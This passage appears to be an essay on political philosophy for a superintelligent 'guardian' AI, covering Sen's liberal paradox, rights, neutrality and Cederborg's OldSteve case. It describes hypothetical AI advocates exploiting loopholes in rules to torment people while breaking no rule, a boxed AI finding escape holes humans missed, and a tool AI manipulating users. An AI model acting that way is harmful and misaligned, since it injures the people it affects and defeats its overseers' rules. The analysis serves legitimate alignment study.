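Sen's theorem doesn't imply that this happens often. If Prude and Lewd each cared only about their own reading, there would be no circle. The theorem matters for a guardian because a guardian can't choose what the people under it care about.

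### Rights that limit the options

The philosopher Allan Gibbard found that rights can conflict even without the Pareto principle. Suppose Ana and Ben own neighbouring houses and may each paint the front white or black. Ana wants the houses to match and Ben wants them to differ. If both are white, Ben prefers to paint his black. Ana then prefers to paint hers black too, Ben switches back to white, and Ana follows, so both houses are white again. Suzumura (2007), in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*, credits Gibbard and Farrell with showing that rights that can form such a loop may contradict one another.

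One repair is to count a person's preference only if it is unconditional. Ana's favourite colour depends on Ben's, so society could override her. This would be a strange rule for a guardian, because it would have to find out why Ana wanted a white house before it knew whether she was entitled to one. The rule also doesn't help with the book. If Prude and Lewd each had a copy, Lewd might want to read his and Prude might want to leave his closed, whatever the other did. Those preferences would be unconditional, but both might still wish that Prude were the one reading.

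Gibbard therefore also let a right lapse when using it would backfire. Prude has a right not to read the book, but if he uses it, Lewd will read the book, which Prude likes even less than reading it himself. So on Gibbard's account, Prude waives his right. Lewd waives nothing, because nobody reading the book is the worst outcome for him. This removes one of the three comparisons, which breaks the circle, and Prude reads the book. *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* (Karni, 1976) describes Gibbard's version of liberalism as consistent with Sen's other conditions.

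The waiver is harder to accept in Gibbard's own example, retold in Mapping Ignorance's *Fifty years of the Paretian liberal paradox*. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for a judge, who wants whatever she wants. Edwin would like to stay single, but he would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If he uses his right to stay single, she will marry the judge, so under Gibbard's rule he has waived that right and marries Angelina. Edwin might well propose if he thought this through, but he has not agreed to anything, and his waiver is only inferred from his preferences. A guardian that followed the rule would be acting on hypothetical consent when it could have asked him.

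Sen preferred to restrict the Pareto principle. People sometimes want something without wanting it to count when society chooses, and Suzumura reconstructs Sen's proposal around this distinction. A "liberal", in his sense, wants a preference of his to count only if it fits with everyone's preferences about their own private matters. Lewd would rather read the book than have nobody read it, and Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself. Respecting both of these private preferences ranks Lewd reading above Prude reading. A liberal Lewd would therefore not want his wish that Prude read the book instead of him to count. Their shared preference for Prude reading over Lewd reading would no longer count as unanimous, and Lewd would read the book.

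One liberal is enough to break the circle, however many people there are, because a preference is no longer unanimous once one person withdraws it. Among 8 billion people there would surely be a liberal, so Sen's paradox threatens a guardian over all humanity less than it threatens a treaty between two powers. Suzumura shows that rights can also coexist with the Pareto principle if people may use them only in ways that satisfy John Rawls's principle of doing the best for the worst-off. But that requires comparing how well off different people are, which the guardian's makers hoped to avoid.

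Nozick's reply in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* is the most useful for a guardian, because he denies that rights rank anything. He writes that rights "do not determine a social ordering but instead set the constraints" on the choice (quoted in Mezzetti). Each person settles some features of the world by using his rights as he likes, and society then chooses among the remaining possibilities. If Lewd reads his copy and Prude leaves his closed, society has nothing more to decide. Tarrant (2004), in *Did John Stuart Mill Reconcile Commitment to Liberty*, similarly locates the conflict in the attempt to combine people's preferences into one ranking and find the best outcome.

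A guardian that only stops interference doesn't need such a ranking. It could let Ana and Ben repaint their houses every week until one of them chose to stop. But this works only if the guardian has no other aim. Roko wants to move the world closer to "the efficient frontier of personal utopia production", which means improving people's utopias until no one's can be improved without making someone else's worse. If a person's utopia includes how other people live, that aim brings back the Pareto principle and, with it, Sen's problem.

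Nozick also assumes that people can all use their rights at once, which requires someone to have divided the rights up properly. If there is only one copy of the book, the baseline determines who owns it, and therefore whether Prude or Lewd has to put up with the other's choice. Prude can lock the book in a drawer and get his favourite outcome if he owns it, whereas Lewd will read it if it is his.

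When Lewd reads, both men would still have preferred another outcome. Tarrant's reading of John Stuart Mill gives one reason not to be too troubled by this. In her account, Mill didn't equate a person's good with satisfying his current preferences, because someone who makes his own choices, including mistakes, may develop preferences he is glad to have. Lewd and Prude might be better off in the long run if each ran his own life, even though both now prefer something else. A guardian could use this as a reason to leave people alone, but not as a reason to decide which of their preferences were the developed ones.

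### Selling the right to read

Prude and Lewd could also make a deal in which Prude promises to read the book and Lewd promises not to. Both are competent and informed, and nobody has threatened them, so the guardian has no grounds to forbid the deal. It would be odd to tell people that their rights belong to them and then stop them from trading those rights.

The deal would need enforcing, because once they have signed, Lewd still wants to read his copy and Prude still wants to leave his closed. If both cheat, they are back where they started. To prevent this, the guardian would have to check what Lewd reads in private and whether Prude skips passages. They could consent to these checks as part of the deal, but a power that no one can defy would then be making Prude finish a novel he hates because Lewd enjoys the thought of him reading it.

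A guardian could allow the deal and enforce only a payment for breaking it, so each of them could still change his mind by paying. For something as minor as a novel, that seems enough. Selling the right to leave a community or choose a religion would be much more dangerous. A million people who disapprove of Ana's loss of faith could each offer her £1 to keep quiet about it. She could refuse, but if she took the money and later wanted to speak openly, a large penalty might silence her for life. The case against enforcing lifelong vows applies here too.

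Trade also rewards people for becoming offensive. Lewd could pretend to love a book that bored him so that Prude would pay him not to read it, much as Smith could buy a television to annoy Jones.

### OldSteve

Prude only wants the book left unread, but some people want others to suffer. Thomas Cederborg argues in *A necessary Membrane formalism feature* (2024) that no fixed boundary would protect anyone from such people if they had superintelligent help. He considers a membrane that keeps all outside influence away from a man called Steve and all information about his interior away from everyone else. Bob, who knew Steve before the membrane existed, wants to hurt him. He has an AI create minds that Steve would care about and make them suffer, and he never tells Steve. The Markov blanket around Steve stays intact because nothing crosses it. Even an AI built to want to respect Steve's membrane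 could carry out Bob's plan without any conflict between its aims.

Cederborg's broader argument begins with the fact that some people want others punished. In ELYSIUM, each advocate would take its aims from one person. If each person had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting Steve punished, about 8,000 of the 8 billion advocates would aim to have him punished, and he would have no say in their aims.

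Only rules would then protect Steve, and the people who write them can close only the loopholes they can think of. Cederborg assumes that an opponent much more intelligent than they are will find others. He compares this to locking a clever AI in a box designed by humans. If it matters that the AI stays inside, plugging every hole a human can find isn't enough, and it would be better not to build an AI that wants to get out. He likewise concludes that Steve can be safe only if no such AI comes to want to hurt him.

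He illustrates this with a case in which every rule of ELYSIUM and every human's advocate works perfectly. Bob is not cruel in this version and would prefer a world with no heretics and no suffering. But it is important to him that an ethical AI built his utopia, and he believes that an ethical AI must punish any heretics who exist. Steve is a heretic, so Bob's advocate has to punish him, and Bob considers the punishment more important than avoiding suffering.

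The advocate may create a mind only if the mind enthusiastically consents to being created, and may not torture it. To hurt Steve within these rules, the advocate designs OldSteve, the man Steve would have become in certain circumstances. Steve regards OldSteve as a version of himself. OldSteve has come to believe he has a moral duty to exist, so he consents enthusiastically. He also suffers horribly, but only because of how his own mind works, so nobody is torturing him. Steve, who doesn't believe OldSteve had any duty to exist, is horrified. The advocate can make many copies with slight variations and keep them alive for a very long time. If Steve hadn't seen OldSteve as himself, the advocate would have designed a different mind to hurt him.

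Bostrom and Shulman's proposal not to create minds that are likely to be miserable could be added as a further rule. It would forbid creating OldSteve, however much he approved of his existence. Rules of this kind are better than Cederborg's argument suggests, because they forbid a result and so cover methods that nobody foresaw. But the advocate could then look for gaps in the definition of misery. It might create a Steve who has learned to love being humiliated and is cheerful all day, so that he would not count as miserable on any test.

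No one in Bob's domain would then be suffering. The only remaining complaint would be Steve's wish that such a man not exist, which concerns what happens inside someone else's boundary. A guardian that gives no weight to Prude's wishes about Lewd can't easily make an exception for Steve. It would have to either treat Steve as unharmed or give weight to some wishes about other people's domains.

### Roko's replies

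Roko first answers that OldSteve is a problem only if the advocates are vastly more capable than the AIs that check for aggression, and he sees no reason why they would be. He adds that in present societies the state is more often too strong for the individual. Roko's answer is a good one for an advocate that tries to break the rules, but Cederborg replies that Bob's advocate never breaks them, so a stronger enforcer would find no violation to stop.

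An enforcer could do more if its makers let it follow the purpose of a rule as well as its wording, as a court might. It could then see that Bob's advocate had created OldSteve to hurt Steve, and put a stop to it. Cederborg notes that Roko's proposal doesn't include an AI that prevents all bad things, or explain how anyone would define them. The main difficulty with discretion is that the more an enforcer can do about harms its makers did not foresee, the more it needs its own understanding of what counts as harm.

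Roko also suggests that the rules could come from negotiation between AIs, which might foresee more than humans can. Cederborg objects that the result depends on what happens if the talks fail. His example is PCEV, a proposed AI that would act on humanity's combined wishes. If its negotiators failed to agree, one chosen at random would get his way. This rule gives a large advantage to anyone who values hurting people, even though it sounds fair. If one negotiator in a hundred would torture everyone else, the other 99 face a 1% chance of torture unless they reach a deal, and they will concede a lot to avoid it. According to Cederborg, this advantage went unnoticed for a long time.

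Roko also proposes hiding people from one another. He argues that Bob's advocate shouldn't be able to want anything for Steve, or even know that Steve exists. If Bob had no memory of Steve, he couldn't ask for OldSteve. Roko concedes that Bob's wishes might still lead to OldEve, a woman with a similar personality who somehow consents to mistreatment that the torture test doesn't detect.

Cederborg had assumed the cosmic block covered only information about what happens inside a utopia. He thinks deleting memories would be both ineffective and harmful. Bob would still believe that an ethical AI must punish heretics, so his advocate would still look for them. It could find clues when advocates discuss who might share a world or when they bargain over one another's computations, and in Steve's influence on his family, classmates and colleagues. The advocates couldn't help design the block either,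 because they are built from people whose memories have already been deleted. Once Bob's advocate found Steve, no rule would stop it from making OldSteve.

Forgetting Steve completely would harm everyone, because people would also have to forget every conversation about him. Two friends might no longer know why they almost stopped speaking a few years ago. An advocate would then have to use these incomplete memories to work out what people really want.

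Paying to block a computation does little for Steve, because the cosmic block would keep him from learning that OldSteve exists. A majority could also use the payments to harm many people. Suppose it holds 55 of the world's 100 units of resources and needs very little to live on. It can give up 45 units to destroy the minority's 45 and still have 10 left. Roko replies that a majority willing to do that would have stopped anyone from building ELYSIUM. Cederborg doubts this, because stopping it would be risky and gain the majority little, while the majority would lose nothing it cared about by hurting the minority afterwards. The people who decide whether to build the system are also ordinary humans who may not foresee what advocates based on their deeper wishes would do.

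Roko would ban threats made to extract resources, as most countries ban protection rackets, but would allow protests in which both sides lose something. This ban would stop extortion by people who would rather not carry out their threats, but not Cederborg's majority, which is content to inflict the harm and doesn't need to threaten anyone first.

Cederborg hasn't shown that every possible set of rules has an undetectable loophole. One well-made rule might stop all 8,000 of his hostile advocates. But the rules would have to hold for as long as ELYSIUM lasted, and Steve could lose everything the first time a rule failed.

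### A say in what others want for you

Cederborg would extend each person's boundary to cover which preferences an AI adopts about her. Steve would have some influence over the aims Bob's advocate adopts about him, and would presumably use it to keep out a wish to punish him. Everyone would have the same protection, so Steve would need no special treatment. Cederborg presents this as a condition that any membrane must meet to protect people from an autonomous superintelligence that takes its aims from billions of humans. He doesn't claim that it is sufficient and hasn't worked out a full design.

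Giving people influence over preferences avoids the contradictions of giving them control over outcomes. Two people who care deeply about the same historical monument can't both control what happens to it. But Ana can have a say in what Ben's advocate wants for her, and Ben can have a say in what Ana's advocate wants for him. The drawback is that an AI with no ill will towards Steve might still knock down a monument he loves, and he would have no claim to stop it.

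Requiring everyone to approve of the result would fail, because two people could be enough to rule out every result. Cederborg imagines a man called Gregg, who thinks any powerful AI has a duty to hurt heretics as much as possible. If two such men regard each other as heretics, each will reject any AI that leaves the other unpunished and any AI that punishes him. Davidad has suggested limiting an AI to changes that everyone prefers to a world without it. If the world's billions of people include two men like this, no such change exists. Cederborg thinks the same problem rules out the fallback Critch hopes for, which all of humanity could be seen as having agreed to.

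The proposal works well on Sen's example. Lewd's AI puts forward the preference that Prude read the book, and Prude rejects it. Prude's AI puts forward the preference that Lewd not read it, and Lewd rejects that. Only their wishes about their own reading remain, so Lewd reads the book and the circle disappears. The outcome is the same as if Lewd were a liberal in Sen's sense, but the proposal doesn't require either man to be one.

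What happens to Bob is less clear. His advocate's aim is to punish heretics, which doesn't mention Steve. If a preference refers only to the people it names, Steve has no influence over the wish to punish heretics, and the protection fails in the case Cederborg designed it for. If a preference refers to everyone it could affect, nearly every preference refers to nearly everyone. A thief, for example, would have a say in whether Ana's AI wanted to stop thieves. Designers could give people influence over wishes to hurt them and exclude wishes to restrain them, but they would then need to define hurting.

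OldSteve raises a similar question. He doesn't exist when the advocate forms its aims, so he has no influence over them. Steve can object only if a preference about OldSteve is also a preference about Steve. Steve thinks it is, but Bob might say Steve and OldSteve are different people. To settle this, the designers would have to take a side on personal identity.

Cederborg accepts that many cases will be unclear, but he thinks the condition is still useful because designers can reject any proposal that plainly fails it, such as ELYSIUM. That is a fair defence of the condition as a test for ruling designs out. The condition is much less helpful to someone who has to build a system, since an unclear case might be the one that lets Bob's advocate through.

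Influence over preferences could also block kind wishes. If Ana's brother may reject any wish that refers to him, her AI can't adopt her wish that he drink less unless he agrees. He might be glad of that, or he might lose the only person who would have kept trying to help him. Cederborg writes of influence and doesn't specify a veto, so a design could give less weight to a refusal of help than to a refusal of harm. Roko is sceptical of the idea and expects influence over one entity's preferences to create more conflict than separate worlds would.

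A reader of Cederborg's post would avoid the danger by not building an AI that acts on its own aims. The reader prefers powerful tools under a democratic world government, with the smallest set of rules that would prevent catastrophe. Cederborg replies that safeguards for a tool can also have hidden gaps. The way a tool explains things might be harmless when people ask how to shut down rival AI projects, but when they ask about a proposal for an autonomous AI, it might influence them so strongly that asking is effectively the same as carrying it out.

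Limits on what an AI may want are easier to justify than limits on what a person may want. Bob can hardly complain that his advocate lacks a wish to punish Steve, because he has no right to a superintelligent accomplice. But the guardian couldn't remove the same wish from Bob's own mind without crossing his boundary. If Bob later made himself as intelligent as his advocate and still wanted to punish Steve, only the rules would protect Steve.

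## Whether the rule can be neutral between values

Bob would probably call rules that protect Steve biased. He wants heretics punished, Steve wants to be left alone, and the guardian enforces what Steve wants. Supporters could answer that the rule treats both men alike, since it would protect Bob from Steve in the same way. Their answer relies on a more general argument with three premises:

1. The guardian's makers can find out where boundaries lie without a theory of what makes a life good.
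2. People with very different values all have reason to accept those boundaries.
3. Enforcing the boundaries favours no way of life over another.

If all three are true, the makers can leave every dispute about the good life to the people who have to live it.

Finding boundaries takes more than facts, since someone has to decide whose boundaries count, who owns what at the start and what makes permission valid. A defender can reply that these judgements concern what people owe one another, not how they should live. John Rawls relies on a similar distinction in *Political Liberalism* (1993), and it handles many cases. We can agree that Ana's kidneys are hers without deciding whether she should become a nun or a drummer. But the limit on Ben's furnace and the test of a patient's competence both required judgements about what is good for people. The makers therefore need parts of a theory of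 the good life, though much less than a full one.

### Critch's conjecture

Even if boundaries involve some values, people who disagree about everything else might still accept them. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch conjectures that living systems of almost any kind tend to develop standard ways of respecting one another's boundaries when they form colonies. He argues that any intelligent being could understand causation and mutual information, so beings with little in common should find it easier to agree on preferences stated in those terms than on more peculiar ones. He thinks "there's a theorem here" but hasn't proved one.

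Respect for boundaries is easy to define in terms of cause and effect, but so is the rule "the stronger party takes what it wants." A theorem would have to show that respect for boundaries does better than such rivals.

Evolutionary biology has a result of roughly this kind. In *Evolution and the Theory of Games* (1982), John Maynard Smith analysed contests between animals over territory. Suppose a territory is worth 4, losing a fight is worth −8, and each animal is the owner in half its contests. If every animal fights as an owner and retreats as an intruder, nobody fights and each averages 2 per contest. In that population, an animal that always fights gets 4 as the owner, but as an intruder it has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 8, an average of −2, so it averages 1 overall. An animal that never fights also averages 1, because it shares the territory when it is the owner and gets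 nothing when it intrudes. Both do worse than animals that respect ownership, so neither can spread and respect for owners is stable.

The opposite convention is just as stable. If every owner gives way to every intruder, nobody fights and each animal again gets 2. Maynard Smith cites a Mexican spider, *Oecobius civitas*, that behaves much like this. When something drives it from its hiding place, it darts into another spider's, and the resident runs off to find a new one. So the mathematics explains why some convention about territory would emerge, but not why it would be the one Critch has in mind.

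The result also depends on intruders risking harm. If an intruder always won unhurt, it would get 4 by taking the territory and nothing by holding back, and respect for owners would disappear. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that the practical benefits of respecting boundaries often come from letting agents with different values but comparable power live together. People under a guardian might be close enough in power to one another for this to apply. But the conjecture gives no reason to expect the guardian to respect their boundaries, and Critch doesn't claim that it does. In *acausal normalcy*, he writes that he strongly suspects AIs wouldn't discover and obey such norms automatically.

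To support neutrality, a theorem would have to start with systems that have no norms and show that those that ask before crossing a boundary come to predominate. It would have to rule out the spider's convention and hold even when some systems are much stronger than others. It would also have to show that the parties draw their boundaries in the same places. Ana and the elders may both respect boundaries and still disagree about whether the one that matters surrounds her or the settlement. Simulations could test parts of this, provided the programmer didn't build the boundaries in.

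Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), searched ethnographic records of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of cooperation, including respect for other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, the society regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where a man could earn admiration by stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid.

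This helps Critch's case, but the elders could cite the same study, because the seven kinds of cooperation also include loyalty to one's group and deference to superiors. If wide agreement is a reason to enforce Ana's property rights, it is also a reason to make her obey the elders.

### An agreement among strangers

Critch has since developed the conjecture in a different way. Suppose Ana and Ben have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow, but the phone network fails before they settle where or when. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, since each expects the other to think of it. Economists call an answer that stands out in this way a Schelling point, after Thomas Schelling.

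In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026), Critch imagines members of every successful civilisation in the universe playing a similar game. Without communicating, each must call stealing either good or bad, and all of them are trying to give the most common answer. He defines stealing, roughly, as taking resources across the boundary of a being capable of cooperation, without its permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. Explaining why a civilisation would struggle if nobody could rely on keeping anything is much easier than explaining how one could flourish by praising theft. The players can expect one another to notice this, so they converge on "bad", an answer that even a player from a civilisation of thieves could work out.

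Critch says that this is a prediction about what the players would answer and doesn't by itself make stealing bad. He also allows that a simple argument can mislead us, for example if 20% of the players say "bad" for an obvious reason and 70% say "good" for a reason too complicated for us to follow.

Part of the agreement comes from what the definition leaves out. Critch excludes stable predation and parasitism because they follow patterns of control that everyone already expects. By the same test, if the elders have for two hundred years taken the property of everyone who left, they aren't stealing from Ana when they take hers. A lord who has always taken half the harvest isn't stealing either. A guardian that enforced only this norm would protect exploitation as long as it was predictable.

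The wording of the question matters too. A reader of *Schelling Goodness* suggests that a civilisation that robs outsiders would find Critch's question unnatural because it combines stealing from one's own group with stealing from outsiders. If these were separate questions, the reader thinks the players would converge on "bad" for the first and "good" for the second. Critch's essay answers that even such a civilisation can see that a larger group of many civilisations would need a norm against theft between its members. That seems plausible for civilisations that expect to deal with one another. But if splitting the question can change the answer, whoever words it has some influence over what everyone appears to agree on.

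A guardian also needs more detail than the game provides. Critch asks only whether stealing counts against an act, other things being equal, and he doesn't expect easy agreement on exceptions such as war, self-defence and emergencies. But much of a guardian's work is dealing with those exceptions.

Critch also separates recognising a norm from endorsing or following it. Americans who aren't Christians, for example, can often tell which Christian values most Americans would name, even if they don't share those values. The elders might likewise predict that most civilisations would condemn them for locking Ana up, and still see no reason to let her out. Critch does argue that beings who follow widely recognised norms attract more partners, but that is a weak reason for a settlement that wants nothing to do with outsiders.

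The elders could use Critch's account to argue against the guardian. Critch thinks the players would condemn a civilisation that threatened lethal force to make another give up its own values, and the elders could say that the guardian is doing this to them. The guardian's defenders would reply that it is only protecting Ana's boundary. The elders would answer that it crossed the settlement's boundary to do so, and the game doesn't determine which boundary takes priority.

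Beings who could reason this well might agree on something other than boundaries. In the discussion of *acausal normalcy*, which concerns civilisations that reach agreements purely by reasoning about one another, the computer engineer Wei Dai asks why they wouldn't combine all their values into one utility function and maximise that. Critch replies that merging is risky because the parties would have to choose a formula, and one of them might exaggerate its preferences to get a larger share. In his view, they would need boundaries to decide whether to merge and on what terms. This is a good argument that people need protection while they bargain, but they may then agree to a rule very different from non-interference.

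People with different values therefore have good reason to want some boundaries, but Critch's work gives them less reason to accept the particular ones a guardian would enforce, especially the one that lets Ana leave.

### What neutrality could mean

Whether enforcing the boundaries favours anyone depends on the kind of neutrality. Rawls distinguishes neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A state is neutral in aim if it doesn't set out to promote one view of the good life over others, and neutral in effect if its policies don't make any view easier or harder to live by. He hoped his own theory was neutral in aim and thought neutrality of effect was impracticable. Charles Larmore, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), focuses more on how a state justifies its principles. He thinks it should do so without assuming that one disputed view of the good life is better than another, and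 that people who disagree should argue from beliefs they still share. Alan Patten proposes a further kind of neutrality in *Equal Recognition* (2014), under which the state helps or hinders rival views equally, however well each then does.

Suppose a town gives every club £100. The choir flourishes, while the astronomers can't afford a telescope and give up. The town was neutral in aim and treated the clubs equally, but its policy wasn't neutral in effect.

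A guardian's effects could be much more lopsided. Carlsmith imagines a group of humans who mainly want to make paperclips. They are kind, law-abiding, and better organised than anyone else. They gradually acquire most of the world's wealth, and then most of the galaxies, through fair and fully informed trades. Everybody else keeps a large and secure back garden, but most of the future's resources become paperclips. A guardian would find no violation at any stage. Carlsmith considers this a catastrophic waste, though he thinks it is very different from a future in which the paperclip makers kill everyone and take their property.

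The single worldwide culture that Ramsahoye fears could also arise without force or planning, if some ideas spread better than their rivals. To prevent this, a guardian would have to support cultures that their members were abandoning. That could lead to what he calls perpetual pluralism, in which variety lasts for ever but nobody learns from it. A guardian that tried to equalise effects would be choosing how many cultures there should be, and would have to interfere constantly to keep the number up.

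Neutrality of aim is much easier to achieve. A guardian could stop the elders from locking Ana in without trying to weaken their religion, just as it would stop atheists from locking her out of a church. But this is a modest achievement, because a rule with a neutral aim can still burden some people's values more than others. A law against wearing hats indoors might be meant only to let people see the stage, but it would still burden religions that require a head covering.

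For a religion that forbids leaving, the main question is whether the rule can be justified to its elders. Larmore would have Ana and the elders look for beliefs they share. The elders don't want outsiders to force them into another faith, and perhaps their own ancestors fled a church that tried. If they object to force when it is used on them, they seem to have a reason not to use it on Ana. They would reply that their ancestors were escaping from error, whereas Ana is escaping from the truth. None of the beliefs they share with her rules out this reply. Rawls would say that a justification need only satisfy reasonable people, meaning those willing to live on fair terms with others who disagree. The elders don't count as reasonable, but only because this definition already includes the value they reject.

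A culture that owns land in common raises a less obvious problem, because it doesn't want to control anyone. The guardian must record someone as the owner. If it gives each member a share that she may sell to outsiders, every sale is voluntary, but the community never gets the land back. If members sell 2% of what remains each year, half will be gone in about 34 years. After a US law of 1887 divided Native American reservations into private plots, Native holdings fell from about 138 million acres to about 48 million by 1934. These figures don't isolate the effect of voluntary sales, because the government declared much of the lost land surplus and sold it. If the guardian instead records the community as the owner and forbids members to sell, it protects the commons, but anyone who departs leaves with nothing. Following Patten's idea, the guardian could offer every group both kinds of title.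 This is probably the fairest solution, but some rule must still determine which kind applies to a field when its users disagree.

Some people also believe that everyone has a duty to relieve preventable suffering. The guardian lets them give away their own money but stops them from taxing anyone else. Carlsmith calls a wish about what other people do within their own space a "meddling preference", and his examples include objecting to a neighbour's paperclips or stamps. A libertarian might put the demand for famine relief in the same category. But that demand, unlike the objection to stamps, is made on behalf of someone who wants the help. Calling it meddling assumes that the food belongs entirely to whoever has it.

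The rule could therefore be neutral in aim, and with care it could treat many ways of life evenly, but it can't be neutral in effect. Its justification will persuade people who already accept that others may live differently, but not some of the people the rule restrains most.

### Worthwhile lives and shared ones

Joseph Raz denies that neutrality is worth having. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that governing one's own life is valuable only if one has worthwhile things to choose between, and that governments should help provide them. He imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on but can't climb out or call for help. The man can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his left ear. Nobody is interfering with him, so a guardian that enforced only non-interference would leave him there.

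Raz's view, called perfectionism, need not involve forcing people to live well. He thinks coercion damages the independence that makes a good life possible, so he would prefer measures such as subsidies for worthwhile activities. A defender of the guardian can leave those measures to communities. One could support orchestras, another could close its casinos, and the guardian would only keep the peace between them. This division of labour answers much of the objection. It also protects people from a guardian with a mistaken theory of the good life, which would be far more dangerous than a ministry of culture with one because nobody could correct the guardian's error.

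However, communities can't make every such decision. No single community controls how people divide up space, and Carlsmith points out that minimal versions of liberal rules would permit a future without love, joy, beauty or even consciousness, as long as everyone lost their property legally. He concludes that people who care about these things must have enough power to preserve them. A guardian under the bare rule couldn't reserve that power for them, so whether they had it would depend on how well they traded.

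Communitarian philosophers object to how the rule seems to view people. Michael Sandel, in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), criticises theories that treat a person as a chooser who exists apart from all her attachments. Ana didn't pick her faith as she might pick a coat, and without it she might not know who she was. Charles Taylor argues in *Atomism* (1979) that people develop the ability to choose their own lives only in a society with the right families, schools and laws. He concludes that anyone who values this ability has a duty to help sustain such a society.

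They worry about cases like the settlement's school. Suppose it has 40 pupils, the fewest it needs to stay open, and teaches in a dialect that only the settlement speaks. If a family with one child moves away, the school closes, and in fifty years nobody may speak the dialect. The guardian would have no violation to record, because everyone acted within their rights.

A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* similarly complains that boundaries have worked so well that we now mistake them for ends in themselves, like people who liked their cars so much that they never got out. The reader thinks too many boundaries make people lonely, and would start with what people are trying to do together, then ask which boundaries would help.

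The plural-community designs can accommodate a good deal of this, though the individual-world designs have no settlement left to protect. In a plural-community design, a settlement may hold its land in common, require everyone to help at harvest and teach children that they belong to one another. Few communitarians want to lock anyone in. But the guardian can't weigh the loss of the dialect against a family's freedom to move, because its rule puts Ana's boundary above the settlement's whenever the two conflict. That may well be right, but it puts the individual first, which is what communitarians dispute.

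### The duty to help

A guardian can also let people die without crossing anyone's boundaries. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* gives the example of an AI that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, then stops maintaining the machines, so people starve.

In the discussion there, a reader replies that the AI may have broken a promise. If it agreed to support people and they planned their lives around that, withdrawing the support takes something from them, much as a thief would. This is a sensible extension of non-interference and would cover most contracts, but it doesn't help people the AI never promised anything. One could add that whoever makes others dependent owes them a safe way out, as a climber who talks a beginner onto a cliff must help him down. Many libertarians could accept this duty because it still comes from something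 the AI did.

Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) describes a child drowning in a shallow pond as a stranger walks past. The stranger didn't push her in and has promised her nothing, but he could save her and only get his clothes muddy. Under a rule that enforces only consent and the right to leave, the superintelligence would neither make him save her nor save her itself.

Defenders of the rule have two main replies. The first is that people remain free to help, and communities can require their members to do so. This is true, but it doesn't help a drowning child if a passerby chooses not to stop. The second is that a guardian could help only by taking resources from people who had wronged nobody. This applies to taxes, but not to a guardian with its own resources, such as the money Neyman's guardian might earn by trade. If it spent that money on pulling children out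 of ponds, it would take nothing from anyone, and it would cross only the child's boundary, at a moment when almost anyone would want to be rescued.

A guardian under side constraints could therefore relieve a great deal of suffering. But it would be hard to keep it neutral, because its makers would have to decide what counts as need and whose need comes first. If its budget could either restore the sight of 1,000 people or save ten lives, somebody would have to compare blindness with death. A guardian could avoid the comparison by helping nobody, but that would leave 1,000 people blind and ten dead, and someone who believes in a duty to relieve suffering wouldn't call that neutral.

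Of all the objections, this one most clearly justifies changing the rule. A guardian that offered people help when they wanted it and it took little effort to give, and that accepted their refusals, would still be far from imposing a complete theory of the good life.

### A master who holds back

Philip Pettit's objection would apply even to a guardian that followed its rule perfectly. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes. The slave does as he pleases but isn't free, because he depends on the master's continuing goodwill. Pettit calls this domination, meaning that one party has the power to interfere in another's choices at will, whether or not it uses that power. A guardian that nobody could defy would seem to put everyone in the slave's position.

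The obvious reply is that the master might change his mind tomorrow, while a guardian bound by its design can't. If it really can't enter Ana's house without permission, it does her no favour by staying out. On this view the guardian is like a mountain, which limits where she can go but doesn't dominate her, because it has no will.

That reply works to the extent that the rule really binds the superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. It also assumes that the rule settles every case in advance, but questions of consent and risk often call for judgement. The more discretion the makers give the guardian in such cases, the more it resembles a master rather than a fixed obstacle like a mountain.

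Unlike a mountain, the machine also has makers. If a few governments or engineers can rewrite its rule, they are in the position of a master over everyone else, however tightly they have bound the machine. Neyman's proposal lets the major powers rewrite the rule together, so a citizen of Laos would depend on their goodwill. If nobody can rewrite it, people in the distant future will live under a decision they had no part in.

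Pettit's own remedy, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), is that the people under a power should share equally in controlling it, so that they can regard an unwelcome decision as bad luck and not as the work of somebody else's will. But if everyone shares control of the guardian, a majority might vote to let the elders keep Ana. A binding rule would protect her only by denying the majority that control. Designers could reduce this conflict by making a few protections almost impossible to change and letting ordinary people challenge the guardian's interpretation of everything else before a panel with power to overrule it. Constitutions do much the same with bills of rights and courts, but the guardian could enforce its rule against a determined population, which a constitution can't do by itself.

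Pettit's argument also supports having a guardian. Without a guardian, Ana depends on the goodwill of the elders, and perhaps of her husband. A guardian would end that domination immediately. She may reasonably prefer one distant power that follows published rules to several close ones that don't, even if Pettit would say she still isn't free.

### A thin morality

Supporters could give up the claim to neutrality and say that the rule is a thin moral view, with few enough commitments that people can accept it from many different starting points. Carlsmith defends liberal norms about boundaries in this way. He thinks drawing the lines probably requires specifically human values, and he doesn't describe the norms as a "neutral arbiter" or claim that a wide range of agents would converge on them. He values them because they let people live together without wanting the same things. For example,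 a liberal can dislike a neighbour's hobby without wanting to take over the neighbour's garden.

This position is more honest than the argument from neutrality, and it survives most of the objections. Defenders of a thin morality can admit that it favors Ana over the elders. They only need to show that it requires less of people than the alternatives do.

Defenders of the rule also need to explain why people who don't share its values should live under it. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling (2025), in *A matter of principle? AI alignment as the fair treatment of claims*, argue that developers must be able to justify an AI's behaviour to the people it affects, who often disagree about what is valuable. They don't think it is enough for an AI to follow its users' intentions or to be helpful, honest and harmless, and would align it with principles that come out of a fair process. For a guardian,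 the question would then be whether the process for choosing the rule treated everyone's claims fairly, rather than whether the rule is neutral. A treaty drafted by two superpowers would probably fail that test. A fairer process might pass, but its participants might not choose non-interference. If most of them were poor, they might well insist on a duty to help.

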